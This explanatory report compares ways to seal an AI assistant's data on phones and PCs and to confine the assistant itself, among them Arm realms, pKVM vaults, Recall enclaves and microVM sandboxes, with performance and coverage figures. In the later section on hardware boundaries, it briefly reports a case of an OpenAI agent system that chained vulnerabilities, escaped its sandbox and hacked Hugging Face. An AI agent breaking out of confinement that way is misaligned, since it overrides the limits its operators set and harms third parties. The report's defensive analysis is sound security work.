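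CCA also requires encryption of realm memory. In the basic version, all realms share one encryption key. An extension called *Memory Encryption Contexts* gives each realm its own key. If a mistake in the RMM's page tables then let one realm read another's page, the first realm should get only scrambled data. The extension allows at most 65,536 contexts, and the monitor must replace a context's key before another realm can reuse that context.

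A realm has no TrustZone-style limit on memory regions and can grow as long as the phone has free memory. But CCA blocks all devices, including the NPU, from realm memory by default. An extension lets a realm check a device's identity and then give it access. Without such access, the assistant's model would have to run on the main processor or exchange data with the NPU through unprotected memory.

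*Extending Confidential Computing for Android*, from Samsung's Islet project, describes how developers could move only the sensitive parts of an Android app into a realm. Unlike ordinary Microdroid, Islet's environment can run Java code, so developers can reuse more of an existing app. The project demonstrates the approach with a small question-answering language model, using virtual Android devices rather than phones.

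### Aster: moving Android's protected guests into realms

Kuhne and colleagues at ETH Zurich investigated whether Android could keep AVF but run its guests in realms. They presented the resulting design, Aster, at the MobiSys conference in June 2026.

They began with Android's *Compatibility Definition Document*, the rules for building a compatible Android device, and found 18 rules that affect AVF, including those that require signed operating systems and the wiping of a guest's pages. Arm's specifications are looser in places. For example, CCA lets the hypervisor in the normal world decide which guests may start, even though it treats that hypervisor as untrusted.

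Kuhne and colleagues also found some of Android's rules ambiguous. One rule says that only a guest and the hypervisor may access pages that the guest owns exclusively, yet guests have to share some pages with Android to communicate. Another forbids giving a guest any function that bypasses Android's security model. Kuhne and colleagues interpret the second rule as requiring a hypervisor with no more access than it needs, a standard that AVF's own hypervisor doesn't meet. This is a demanding interpretation of a broadly worded rule, and AVF would look better under a literal one.

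They then compared four ways to place Android and its guests, and graded the work that each of the 18 rules would require.

| Android in | Guests in | No change | Small change | New security architecture | Major rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realm world | Normal world | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Realm world | Secure world | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Normal world | Secure world | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Normal world | Realm world | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

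Putting Android in a realm requires another host in the normal world to schedule it and relay its requests. It also requires the phone to encrypt all of Android's memory, which reduces speed and battery life and may stop some hardware from working. With Android in a realm and the guests in the secure world, neither side can read the other's memory, but they also can't exchange data directly, so every message has to pass through the extra host.

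Keeping Android in the normal world and putting its guests in the secure world avoids the extra host. But the secure world's existing software checks its virtual machines when the phone starts rather than when an app requests one, and they all share one encryption key. The last placement, which Aster builds on, keeps Android in the normal world and puts guests in realms. It needs no major rewrite because the RMM already creates, measures and wipes virtual machines on demand.

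Aster makes five main changes to standard CCA:

- It adds a second granule protection table, which applies while the realm world runs and hides Android's memory except for pages that Android has shared. In standard CCA, an attacker who took over the RMM could read the mail app. With Aster, they would have to defeat the monitor too.
- It gives each guest its own encryption key and uses a separate key for memory shared with Android.
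- The RMM checks each guest against a list of approved software before starting it.
- The RMM joins Android's DICE chain, so guests can still obtain their attestation certificates and sealing secrets.
- Guests can reach the secure world's protected storage, which records the latest version of their data.

The last change addresses the attack in which Android restores an old record showing the electricity bill as unpaid. When a guest starts, Android sends it an encrypted copy of its whole file system, and the guest compares the copy's hash with the latest hash in protected storage. The guest then works on the files in its own memory and returns a new encrypted copy when it shuts down. Because changes reach storage only at shutdown, a sudden stop probably loses more of them than before. Aster records that the shutdown was forced, so the assistant could at least know to check with the electricity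 company before paying again.

### What the Aster tests measured

Kuhne and colleagues had no processor with CCA, so they used two substitutes. One was QEMU, a program that imitates an Arm computer in software, which they ran on an Intel server. It could run Android with Aster, but Android took about 20 minutes to start, so they used QEMU to check that the design worked and to count instructions. On Arm's own simulator, Android took more than 12 hours to start.

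The other, a Radxa Rock 5B, provided the timings. This small Arm board has 16 GB of memory and an older processor without realm hardware, so the team used OpenCCA, a research framework that runs CCA's software on such boards. The board also couldn't run the version of Android that Aster needs, so the team used ordinary Linux and rebuilt the steps for launching a guest there.

Aster increased the board's startup time from 11.79 to 12.64 seconds. An ordinary AVF guest took about 2.8 seconds on average to start, compared with about 8.2 seconds for a guest in a realm without Aster's changes and about 10.4 seconds for one with the full design. Most of the added delay therefore comes from using realms at all, particularly from moving memory into the realm world one granule at a time. An assistant that started a new guest for each bill would be annoyingly slow on such a board, but one that stayed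 running would incur the delay only once.

Once the guests were running, Aster added little overhead compared with ordinary AVF: 2.7% on a set of processor tests, 1.5% on bandwidth tests and 1.8% on latency tests. Kuhne and colleagues also ran four applications: a calculator, a cryptographic key generator, a one-time password generator and a compiler. The average overhead was 2.2%, but the password generator ran slightly faster in a realm, while the compiler took nearly 13% longer. Kuhne and colleagues attribute the slowdown in longer-running programs to the processor clearing its cached address lookups each time it switches between Android and the guest.

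The compiler result may be more relevant to an assistant than the average, because a language model also keeps the processor busy for long periods. But none of the tests included a language model, and each guest had one processor core and 1 GB of memory. The timings also leave out the time that real CCA hardware would spend checking memory accesses and encrypting memory, because the board has no granule protection hardware and the prototype assigned encryption keys without encrypting anything. Kuhne and colleagues list slower memory access as one reason phone makers leave encryption off.

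### Is a protected virtual machine "hardware-isolated"?

Ang and Jiang call AISeal's vault "hardware-isolated", while Kuhne and colleagues write that AVF is not a trusted execution environment. Both groups describe the same pVM and largely agree on how it works.

Google's term is accurate in that a circuit in the processor blocks each forbidden read, and Android's kernel can't switch that circuit off. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) overstates the weakness in stating that hardware-enforced mechanisms do not protect AVF's guests.

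Kuhne and colleagues object that the circuit enforces whatever pKVM writes in the tables. One wrong entry could expose page 6 to Android, and nothing else would catch the mistake. pKVM can also read the memory of Android and every guest, so an attacker who takes it over can read all of that memory too. A realm adds a second check controlled by different software. Kuhne and colleagues also point out that phone makers can leave normal-world memory unencrypted, and that those who do encrypt it use a single key for the whole normal world. Ang and Jiang's claim that personal data stays "cryptographically isolated" is therefore more accurate for the encrypted index in storage than for the same index in a running guest's memory.

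A third objection is that the operating system's vendor supplies pKVM, whereas Arm and the phone's manufacturer supply the RMM. Kuhne and colleagues prefer the RMM partly for this reason, and they expect it to be easier to verify. Vafeiadi Bila (2024) reports that Arm has formally verified the RMM's specification and an implementation in C. But pKVM has its own certification and may be the smaller program. Abdollahi and colleagues put the RMM at about 27,000 lines of code, well above the Android Open Source Project's count for pKVM. Islet notes that CCA also lets manufacturers write their own versions of its trusted components, so Arm's verification may not cover the RMM on a particular phone. On a Pixel, Google supplies both the operating system and the phone, so moving from pKVM to an RMM might not remove Google from the trusted parties.

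A pVM and a realm should both keep the account number secret from a malicious app, and from an attacker who controls Android's kernel but finds no flaw in pKVM. A realm gives better protection against an attacker who has also broken pKVM. It also gives better protection against someone who has taken over the secure world, because TrustZone software can read a pVM's memory but not a realm's. If a pVM's memory is unencrypted, a thief with laboratory equipment may be able to read it directly from the memory chips.

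Realms also depend on page tables for some of their protection. The granule protection table separates worlds, but not one realm from another, because all realms belong to the realm world. The RMM keeps realms apart with second-stage page tables, as pKVM does for pVMs, and separate encryption keys provide a backup.

### Separate security chips

Some phones keep their most sensitive keys in a separate security chip, such as the Titan M2 in Google's Pixel phones. The chip has its own processor, memory and storage, and defences against physical tampering. Android calls such a keystore *StrongBox*. If the electricity company's app stores its signing key there, an attacker who controls Android, pKVM and the secure world still can't copy the key, but may be able to request signatures with it.

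The chip offers this protection partly because it does little. It supports fewer cryptographic methods than the main processor and works more slowly. Google's first Titan M, from 2018, had 64 kilobytes of working memory. A language model with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, needs about 4 gigabytes, more than 60,000 times as much. Newer chips are more capable, but by a far smaller factor. A phone can instead run the assistant in a pVM or realm and have the chip sign its payments. This protects the key, but the chip can't verify that the payee is really the electricity company.

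| | Who or what must be trusted to keep contents secret | Memory encryption | Capacity | In phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pVM | Processor, boot firmware, monitor, secure-world software, pKVM | Optional; one key shared with Android | Gigabytes, if the phone has memory free | Yes, on phones that support protected guests |
| Secure world | Processor, boot firmware, monitor, secure operating system | Required on chips with CCA; one key for the whole world | Usually small; research systems have run language models | Nearly all Arm phones |
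| Realm | Processor, boot firmware, monitor, RMM | Required; one key per realm with the extension | Gigabytes, if the phone has memory free | None confirmed by December 2026 |
| Security chip | The chip, its firmware and its maker | Varies; secrets can stay inside the chip | Keys and very small programs | Pixels and some other phones |

All four also depend on the code inside the protected area.

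### Realms in phones on sale in late 2026

No phone on sale in December 2026 is confirmed to support realms. In April, Abdollahi and colleagues wrote that no native CCA hardware was commercially available, and in June, Kuhne and colleagues reported that they could not find a suitable board. A phone released since then could support realms, but its manufacturer would have good reason to advertise this.

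A phone with a recent Arm processor may not support realms. WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* explains that realms were an optional feature of Armv9.2, so chip makers could leave them out. Even if the chip has them, the phone's manufacturer has to include an RMM in the firmware, and Android has to be able to use it.

Schenck (2026), in *Qualcomm's latest Snapdragon chips are compatible with Android's Linux Terminal app*, reported in November that the REDMAGIC 12 Pro was the first Snapdragon phone confirmed to work with Google's Linux Terminal. The app needs AVF and a compatible type of virtual machine, but it doesn't need realms. Its presence also doesn't show that the phone supports pVMs, because the Terminal can run in a virtual machine that Android can inspect.

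## Sealing the assistant's data and limiting the assistant's reach

A company that promises to "isolate the agent" may mean either of two protections. *Sealing* protects the assistant's data from the operating system and other apps. *Confinement* treats the assistant itself as the threat and limits it to the data and apps its task needs. Because the two guard against different threats, a device can have one without the other.

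Suppose a phone runs the assistant and its personal index in a pVM, and the owner has let the assistant read the whole mailbox and operate every app. An attacker who takes over Android's kernel still can't read the electricity account number in the index. But while the assistant looks for the bill, it may also read a letter from a hospital, and it could pay the $120 from a savings app that the owner never meant it to use. Both can happen while sealing works, because nothing outside the pVM reads its memory.

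A second phone runs the assistant as an ordinary app that may open only the mail app and the electricity company's app, so even a badly confused assistant can't reach the savings app. However, an attacker in the kernel can copy the account number from the assistant's memory. Such an attacker is realistic, as Maar (2026) shows in *OEMpocalypse Now* by giving an ordinary app root access (full administrator control) on a Galaxy S26 Ultra with a locked bootloader. Maar used the same strategy against recent phones from Xiaomi and Oppo.

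Sealing and confinement are easy to confuse, partly because a virtual machine can provide both. In Patil and Ang's terms, one-way isolation protects Android from a guest, which is confinement, while two-way isolation also protects the guest from Android, which is sealing. A protected virtual machine (pVM) provides two-way isolation, so it seals the assistant's data and also stops the assistant from reading Android's private memory. But the assistant can't pay a bill unless Android gives it the email and carries out the payment, and the hypervisor, pKVM, doesn't check which emails Android shares or which actions Android performs.

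### AISeal's vault

AISeal mainly seals the assistant's data. Ang and Jiang describe a single pVM that holds a database of personal context, language models and agents. A separate pVM for each would isolate them better from one another, but every pVM needs its own kernel and memory. Google chose a shared pVM partly to save memory and battery.

Ang and Jiang illustrate the design with an assistant that summarises the user's schedule. With the electricity bill, the complete design would work roughly like this:

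1. Android passes the email to the database in the vault, which indexes the text and stores it encrypted.
2. The user asks the assistant to pay the bill. An agent in the vault looks up the company's account number and its earlier bills.
3. A model in the vault compares the new bill with the old ones.
4. Outbound controls let only the result cross back to Android, for example a request to pay $120 to the electricity company.

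Android handles the email at step 1 and the payment at step 4, so the design does little to hide this bill from a compromised host, but it does protect the years of other material the assistant consults between those steps.

Google has not finished all of this. Ang and Jiang's wording distinguishes what AISeal uses today from what Google has designed or plans to add.

| Part | Google's description | Status in October 2026 |
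|---|---|---|
| Shared pVM | One protected environment for several AI services | Introduced, for phones that support protected guests |
| Personal database | Encrypted local storage and indexing, with AppSearch as the reference version | In current use; manufacturers can substitute their own database |
| On-device models | Foundation models that run in the vault through AICore | Planned, as "future integrations" |
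| Agents | Assistants that combine private context with a local model | Part of the design; the full version needs the models |
| Internal access rules | Services work together without exposing raw data | Presented as a feature, in general terms |
| Outbound controls | Only the final, intended answer leaves | A design aim |

The database is the most concrete part. Google's engineers began moving AppSearch, Android's built-in search index since Android 12, into a virtual machine well before the announcement. *Switch AppSearchUserInstance to isolated storage and delete prior icing* (Saveliev, 2025) changed the code in May 2025 so that AppSearch uses the new storage and deletes the old index. Without that deletion, sealing a new copy of the account number would not protect it, because an old copy would remain on the host. Two months later, *ISS* (Zhao, 2025) added code that deletes the virtual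 machine if someone turns isolated storage off.

Both changes depend on a feature flag, a switch that lets Google ship code without activating it. A given phone may therefore not keep its index in a pVM, even though the changes are in Android's source code.

Another change, Jin's *Define a new permission for appsearch isolated storage service*, allows only modules signed with the phone's platform key to call the storage service, so a torch app from an app store can't query the database. But Android enforces this permission, so attackers in the kernel could probably get around it, just as they could get around the restriction on opening channels to a guest.

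### A database without a model beside it

AICore is the Android service that runs Google's small Gemini Nano models on the phone. Until Google connects it to the vault, an assistant that uses AICore has to take the relevant records out of the database and give them to a model outside the vault. An attacker in the kernel could wait for the assistant to look up the electricity account, then read the account number as it passes through host memory. Sealing the database alone still has some value, because the attacker would get only the records the assistant uses, not the whole index at once.

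Android already separates models from other software, but by different means. *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, aospbooks' guide to Android's source code, describes a framework called OnDeviceIntelligence that runs language models in an isolated process. Android gives this process very few permissions of its own. This confines the model well, since a faulty model can't open the user's photos by itself. But it doesn't seal the process's data from the host, because Android's kernel manages the process's memory and can read it.

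Moving the model into the secure domain is probably harder than moving the database, because the model needs far more memory and access to the phone's NPU. Running the model in the cloud would avoid both problems, but the records would then have to leave the phone.

Google also uses pKVM beyond AISeal's database. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* lists pKVM among the technologies that protect data for proactive features such as Magic Cue, which offers information from the user's messages and other apps when it seems useful. The list also includes Private Compute Core, an area that Android itself separates from other apps, and Private AI Compute, Google's protected cloud service. The list doesn't match technologies to features, so it doesn't show that Magic Cue's data always sits in a pVM.

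AISeal's internal access rules confine agents within the sealed area. An agent paying the electricity bill should be able to get the account number but not the hospital letter, although both may be in the same database. Because pKVM doesn't separate programs within a guest, an attacker who used a bug in one agent to take over the guest's kernel could read the other agents' data.

### Samsung's and Microsoft's protected stores

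Samsung has a separate store for each app, whereas Google has a shared vault. According to Samsung, its *Knox Enhanced Encrypted Protection* (KEEP) creates encrypted storage environments in the phone's secure storage area, and each app can open only its own. The Personal Data Engine uses KEEP and works out the owner's routines and preferences for features such as Now Brief, a daily summary. If the engine inferred that the owner pays the electricity company around the tenth of each month, KEEP would hold that inference, and another app could not reach it through its own store.

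Knox Vault, Samsung's tamper-resistant security hardware, should also make the data much harder to recover from a stolen phone's storage. But the Personal Data Engine has to decrypt its records before using them. If it does so in ordinary memory, an attacker in the kernel can read them, however well the hardware protects the keys. Samsung compares KEEP to a private suite within a house and its older Secure Folder to a separate guesthouse. A pVM provides stronger separation than this comparison suggests KEEP does, because it protects the data while software is using it.

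Microsoft's Recall comes closer to AISeal in this respect. Recall regularly saves screenshots of a Windows PC so that the user can search them later. If the user opens the electricity bill in a browser, Recall may store a screenshot of the bill and the text in it. Security researchers found that in the first version, from 2024, other software running as the same user could read this material. Microsoft postponed the release and published a new design that September.

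In the new design, Recall encrypts the snapshots and their search index. The computer's *Trusted Platform Module*, a security component, protects the encryption keys, and only code in a *virtualization-based security enclave* can use them. Windows' hypervisor divides the machine into two trust levels. The ordinary Windows kernel runs in the lower one, and the enclave runs in the higher one alongside a small secure kernel. The hypervisor controls the second-stage page tables, so even an administrator or an attacker in the ordinary kernel can't read the enclave's memory.

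This technique is much the same as pKVM's, but it protects only part of an ordinary Windows program, called an enclave. A developer can write an enclave without building a whole guest virtual machine around it. The rest of the program has to pass requests to the enclave and display its answers.

Recall also requires the user to sign in with Windows Hello, normally with a face or fingerprint, before the enclave decrypts anything, and the authorisation expires after a time. Malware that runs while the user is away therefore can't get last month's bill just by requesting it from the enclave. Without this check, a sealed store would rely on the caller's identity alone. Search results must leave the enclave to appear on the screen, and researchers have since tested how well Windows protects them outside it.

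Recall combines strong sealing with weak confinement. Its enclave protects the data it stores, but the feature collects whatever appears on the screen, apart from apps and websites that the user excludes and sensitive items that a filter recognises. Unlike an assistant that pays one bill, Recall has no task that could limit what it needs.

### Per-app permission on Android

Android limits assistants mainly by requiring the user's permission for each app, which Singh had to grant before Gemini could use Uber. Google also says Gemini starts automating an app only when the user tells it to.

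Android's Computer Control framework lets assistants operate apps through the apps' screens. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the assistant first requests access to specific apps, and the system asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, Android runs those apps on a virtual device, similar to casting a phone's screen to a television. The assistant can capture the virtual device's screen and send it taps, swipes and text, and can hand control back to the user for a step such as confirming a transaction.

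In the electricity bill example, the virtual device would show the electricity company's app, while the user's banking app would stay on the main screen, where the assistant couldn't see it. Doubao's maker took a riskier approach by letting its assistant inject taps into any app.

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that the user can change Gemini's general permission for screen automation at any time. Google also promised settings later in 2026 for turning automation on app by app, and an addition to Android's Privacy Dashboard showing which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. The dashboard addition would help a user notice a mistake after it happens, when a payment may already have gone through.

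AppFunctions, the route in which an app publishes functions for assistants to call, has a more elaborate set of checks. aospbooks traces them through system_server, a privileged process that runs many of Android's central services. When an assistant calls the electricity app's payment function:

1. system_server checks that the assistant holds the permission to execute app functions.
2. It checks that the assistant is on a list of approved agents.
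3. It looks up the access flags for this assistant and this app. The user may have granted access, or the system may have granted it in advance.
4. It connects to the electricity app, which accepts such calls only from system_server.

The app also receives the assistant's name and signing details, so its developer can refuse callers. Android records each call, including the time, the duration and whether the user asked for it directly or scheduled it.

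Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says developers are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, whereas Computer Control leaves the phone's preinstalled assistant in control. For example, an electricity company could publish a function that pays only the current bill in full. With Computer Control, the assistant can press anything the app displays, including a button that cancels the contract.

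Even AppFunctions' permission is broader than the task. The access flags apply to one assistant's use of a whole app, so they can keep the assistant out of the savings app but can't limit it to one function or one bill in the electricity app. If the electricity app publishes one function for paying bills and another for closing the account, permission to use the app covers both, unless the developer disables one or adds a further check. The problem is worse with the mail app, because the assistant needs only one email, but permission to operate the app's screen can expose the whole mailbox.

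Employers can set wider limits. Bayton's *Android 17 enterprise features* reports that Android 17 blocks this kind of automation by default in work profiles, which keep an employer's apps and data separate. If the bill arrives at a work email address, the assistant can't open the managed mail app to find it.

Gemini's screen automation is also a working example of confinement without sealing. Even if Android keeps Gemini out of the savings app completely, Google's servers still receive the electricity app's screen, because they work out where to scroll, tap and type, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*.

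### Separate accounts on Windows

An agent that runs as an ordinary desktop program can open every document its user can. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing an *agent workspace* in Windows 11 that gives each agent its own user account and desktop session. The user can keep working on the main desktop while the agent uses apps in its own session.

Windows already controls file access by account, so the same rules can apply to agents. A user might let the agent read the Downloads folder, where the electricity bill is, but not Pictures. The preview covered folders such as Documents, Downloads and Desktop, and Microsoft later added a permission prompt for them. Permission applies to a whole folder, so an agent allowed to read the bill in Downloads can also read any payslips or passport scan stored there.

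The separate account also lets Windows record the agent's actions separately from the user's, but it does not seal the agent's data. An administrator can normally read other accounts' files, and an attacker running code in the Windows kernel can read any ordinary process's memory. Microsoft described the workspace as more efficient than a full virtual machine. It is more efficient because the agent and the user share the same Windows kernel, so an agent that exploited a bug in that kernel could escape the workspace.

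### MicroVMs for agents that run code

This risk is greater for coding agents, which write programs and run them on their users' computers. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which runs on Macs, puts such an agent inside a *microVM*, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own small Linux kernel. SideKernel's design assumes that the agent has become hostile and has full control inside the sandbox. It treats an agent that an attacker has tricked the same as one that has made a dangerous mistake.

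Most built-in sandboxes for coding agents share the host's kernel or rely on a programming language's own barriers, including, according to Prasakis, those of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. In a sandbox with a shared kernel, the agent's programs make system calls to the same kernel that protects the user's files, so a single kernel bug could let an attacker escape. In a microVM, the programs call the guest's kernel instead, and an attacker who takes over that kernel must still break out through the virtual machine monitor. Prasakis accepts that this makes microVMs stronger than containers, a common form of shared-kernel isolation, but leaves open how they compare with macOS's own policy-based sandbox.

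Suppose a user keeps electricity bills in a folder on a Mac and asks a coding agent to write a script that totals them. The user opens the folder and starts SideKernel, which automatically shares that folder with the microVM. The agent can read, change or delete anything in the shared folder, but it can't reach the rest of the disk. To get a file from somewhere else, it has to request it, and the user must approve the request outside the sandbox. A user who starts SideKernel from the home folder would expose nearly all their files to the agent.

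SideKernel handles the agent's login more strictly. A small program on the Mac, outside the microVM, intercepts the agent's requests to its model provider and adds the credentials. After the first sign-in, the agent can use the account without having the credentials, so it can't leak them. Prasakis hasn't yet extended this to other secrets, such as a password for the electricity company's website. A network setting can also block all outside traffic except to the model provider, though users can't yet allow other destinations.

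Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests of practical features, such as file sharing and saving installed software. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis chose the tests and built one of the products. The tests measured convenience rather than resistance to attack, so they don't show that SideKernel confines a hostile agent better than the others do.

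Convenience may matter a lot. In Prasakis's informal survey, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents currently ran them in a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never done so, 60% had never considered it. The respondents came mainly from Prasakis's professional and university circles, and a third worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary users could well be lower.

A microVM of this kind confines the agent but doesn't seal any data from macOS, which creates the microVM and can read its memory. That is acceptable when the threat is the agent itself. But if malware took over macOS, it could read the electricity account number inside the microVM.

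### Hardware and operating-system boundaries

All of these products run on processors that enforce memory permissions. In the table, "hardware-backed" means that the main boundary doesn't depend on the kernel it is meant to protect against. That kernel is the device's own for sealing, and the one the agent's programs can call directly for confinement.

| Product | Main aim | Boundary | Hardware-backed? |
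|---|---|---|---|
| AISeal | Sealing | pKVM's second-stage page tables | Yes, around the vault; software separates services inside it |
| Samsung KEEP | Sealing | Encryption for each app, with Knox Vault | Yes for protection by Knox Vault; ordinary app memory depends on Android |
| Microsoft Recall | Sealing | Enclave and Windows' hypervisor | Yes, until results leave the enclave |
| Gemini's app permissions | Confinement | Android's permission checks and virtual device | No |
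| Windows agent workspace | Confinement | Separate account and session | No |
| SideKernel | Confinement | MicroVM with its own kernel | Yes, against the agent; macOS remains trusted |

Relying on the operating system is a more serious weakness for sealing than for confinement, because sealing exists largely to protect data after the operating system has been compromised. Confinement can rely on an uncompromised operating system, provided the agent can't easily attack it. A phone assistant that only chooses where to tap has few ways to exploit a kernel bug, but a coding agent can write and run an exploit. Prasakis cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system chained several vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A separate kernel is well worth the overhead for such agents, though it is still software that a capable agent may defeat.

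If malware takes over Android's kernel, it can change the access flags that confine Gemini, or bypass Gemini and press Pay in the electricity app itself. The user could then lose $120 even if AISeal keeps the index secret.

Hardware-backed sealing may spread to new kinds of phones. In May 2026, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that OpenAI was planning a phone whose security features included pKVM and "inline hashing", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI might be fast-tracking its AI phone* (2026). Kuo expected mass production as early as the first half of 2027, with a customised MediaTek processor. OpenAI had not announced the phone or commented on the report. In October, Shaik (2026) reported in *AI firms planning to launch phones to rival Apple, Samsung, and others* that Qualcomm's chief executive had since said some AI companies had started work on phones. This makes the general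 idea more plausible but doesn't confirm Kuo's details. If the report is right, pKVM would let OpenAI seal an assistant's data from the phone's main system. OpenAI would still have to decide which apps the assistant could open and what it could do in them.

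## Where personal data leaves the protected domain

A secure domain protects the electricity bill only while the bill is inside it. *Coverage* is the share of a task's data path that lies inside the domain. The path includes every place where software holds the data in readable form, from the email's arrival to the payment.

Suppose a phone keeps the assistant's personal index in AISeal's vault, the other parts are as they were in October 2026, and an attacker controls Android's kernel.

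| Stage | What happens | Where the readable data is |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The mail app downloads and displays the bill | Outside, in the mail app's memory |
| Index | The assistant looks up the account number and earlier bills | Inside the vault |
| Model | A model compares the new bill with the old ones | Outside, until Google moves AICore's models into the vault |
| Screen | Android shows the payee and the $120 | Outside |
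| Payment app | The electricity company's app sends the payment | Outside |
| Cloud | A larger model works out where to tap in the app | Outside the phone, on ordinary servers or in another secure domain |

According to AndroidGuys' *Google details security and privacy framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android*, Gemini has to ask for confirmation before a purchase, so the assistant can't avoid the screen stage.

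Only one of the six stages is inside the vault, and moving the model there would make it two. The stages hold very different amounts of data, so the count alone doesn't show how much is protected. The index might cover 20,000 emails, while the model receives only the 13 electricity bills that the assistant takes out.

If the mail app keeps its own readable copies of those emails, the vault mainly protects data that exists nowhere else, such as links between apps and facts the assistant has inferred.

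### Memory, speed and battery

Moving the model inside would protect the 13 bills too, but models are large. A model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs:

```
4,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 16,000,000,000 bits = 2 GB
```

This is a minimum because compressed models also store scaling factors and usually keep some parameters at higher precision. For example, Abdollahi and colleagues used a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B that took up 773 MB, although a billion parameters at 4 bits would need only 500 MB.

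The model also needs working memory, mostly for the *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. In a model with 32 layers that stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per layer, at 2 bytes each, the cache takes up 131,072 bytes per token. If the 13 bills come to 6,000 tokens, it needs about 0.8 GB.

The total is then 2.8 GB, about a quarter of the 11 GB that Farina and colleagues list for their Pixel 7 Pro. Android could stop the guest between tasks to free this memory, but the user would have to wait for the model to reload.

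Speed depends heavily on which part of the chip runs the model. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so 6,000 tokens require about 48 trillion operations. A main processor that sustains half a trillion operations per second would take 96 seconds to read the bills, while an NPU that sustains 10 trillion would take about 5.

The NPU helps less once the model starts generating text, because the chip has to read nearly all 2 GB of parameters from memory for each new token. If the memory supplies 50 GB per second, neither processor can generate more than 25 tokens per second.

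All this work drains the battery, and an NPU generally uses less energy per operation than the main processor. Neither AnBridge nor AgenTEE, the two research systems described below, comes with battery measurements, so it is unclear how moving an assistant's model into the protected domain affects energy use.

### AnBridge on a Pixel 7 Pro

AnBridge helps developers move an existing app's AI code into a pVM. Android apps are mostly written in Java or Kotlin, but their AI libraries do the heavy calculations in *native code*, which runs directly on the processor. Native code often needs objects from the Java side. Farina and colleagues found that about 36% of the native functions in TensorFlow Lite, a popular AI library, used such objects. Microdroid has no Java interfaces, so these functions fail if a developer copies them into a pVM unchanged.

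AnBridge leaves the Java objects on the host. If native code in the guest needs the text of the electricity bill, AnBridge forwards the request to the app, which reads the text and sends it back. Binder, Android's usual system for such requests, can carry at most 40 KB, so AnBridge opens a separate connection for anything larger.

Farina and colleagues compared this arrangement with the same code running outside a guest. The often-quoted overhead of 2 to 14% applies to their main network and display tests, but other cases were much slower.

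| Task | Change in time with AnBridge |
|---|---|
| Download 100 KB to 1 MB with a single call | 2–5% longer |
| Download 1 MB in 8 KB pieces | 24% longer |
| Display an image, in the main cases | About 14% longer |
| Display a 10 KB image | 63–95% longer |
| Classify a photo of food | 4% longer |
| Check a social media comment against a policy | 0.7% longer |
| Predict the user's food habits | 2.7 times as long |
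| Load a 26 MB model for the first time | 3.7 times as long |

Each crossing between the guest and the host takes a roughly fixed time, which adds little to a long calculation but accounts for most of the running time of a short one. The food-habits prediction, for example, took 0.3 milliseconds without protection. An assistant should therefore request the whole bill at once rather than line by line.

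None of the tests used a large language model. The guest had 250 MB of memory, and the largest model tested was 26 MB, about 1/77 the size of the 2 GB model above. The results show that crossings can add little overhead, but not that a phone can comfortably run an assistant's model inside a guest.

AnBridge protects against an attacker who controls Android, but it assumes that pKVM is sound. Farina and colleagues exclude side channels, bugs in the guest's own code and malicious input from the host. They also treat the Java objects as data that needs no protection. That choice makes sense for a company that wants to hide its model, but in the bill example, the email text and the finished payment request would both be Java objects in host memory.

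### AgenTEE's separate realms

AgenTEE divides an assistant among several realms, the confidential virtual machines of Arm's newer architecture. One realm runs the agent's code, another runs the language model, and others can run third-party apps. The realms communicate through memory that Android can't read. Each realm's owner checks the realm's attestation before sending it secrets such as the model's parameters. If the electricity company put its app in a realm, the app's login token would also be inside a secure domain, so part of the payment stage would be protected.

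Abdollahi and colleagues tested AgenTEE with a chatbot and a travel planner on the same kind of Radxa board that Kuhne and colleagues used to time Aster. The board has no realm hardware. The times are medians over nine queries.

| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | AgenTEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 s | 98.25 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 s | 289.55 s | 4.2% |
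| Travel planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 s | 170.77 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 s | 485.18 s | 4.9% |

Abdollahi and colleagues report 4.08% overhead for the last case, but their measured times give 4.9%. Both figures fit their overall claim of less than 5.15%. AgenTEE added at most about 2.5% compared with ordinary virtual machines, so virtual machines themselves account for much of the overhead.

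Even without protection, the chatbot took nearly five minutes per answer with Llama, a small model. A phone's processor would be faster, but the 5% slowdown is between two systems that both run the model without an AI accelerator. If an ordinary assistant uses the phone's NPU and the protected one can't, the slowdown could be many times larger.

AgenTEE mainly protects companies. Its threat model covers model, agent and app providers who distrust one another and the software on the user's device. It assumes that users trust their own devices, including the Android side. An ordinary Android app receives the user's requests and passes them to the agent's realm. If an attacker controlled Android, AgenTEE would still protect the model's parameters, but the attacker could read requests such as "pay my electricity bill" as the user typed them and the answers as they appeared on the screen.

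### Accelerators inside secure domains

Abdollahi and colleagues expect an upcoming extension to Arm's architecture to let realms use GPUs and NPUs securely. They also cite PORTAL, a 2025 research design for giving realms fast access to devices on mobile chips. *TZ-LLM* (2025) had instead let TrustZone and Android take turns using the NPU.

AnBridge's prototype temporarily donates a device to the guest, and Android can't use it until the guest returns it. If the assistant held the GPU while it read the 13 bills, the display might stutter. Farina and colleagues leave safer ways of sharing complex hardware, such as GPUs and touchscreens, to future work.

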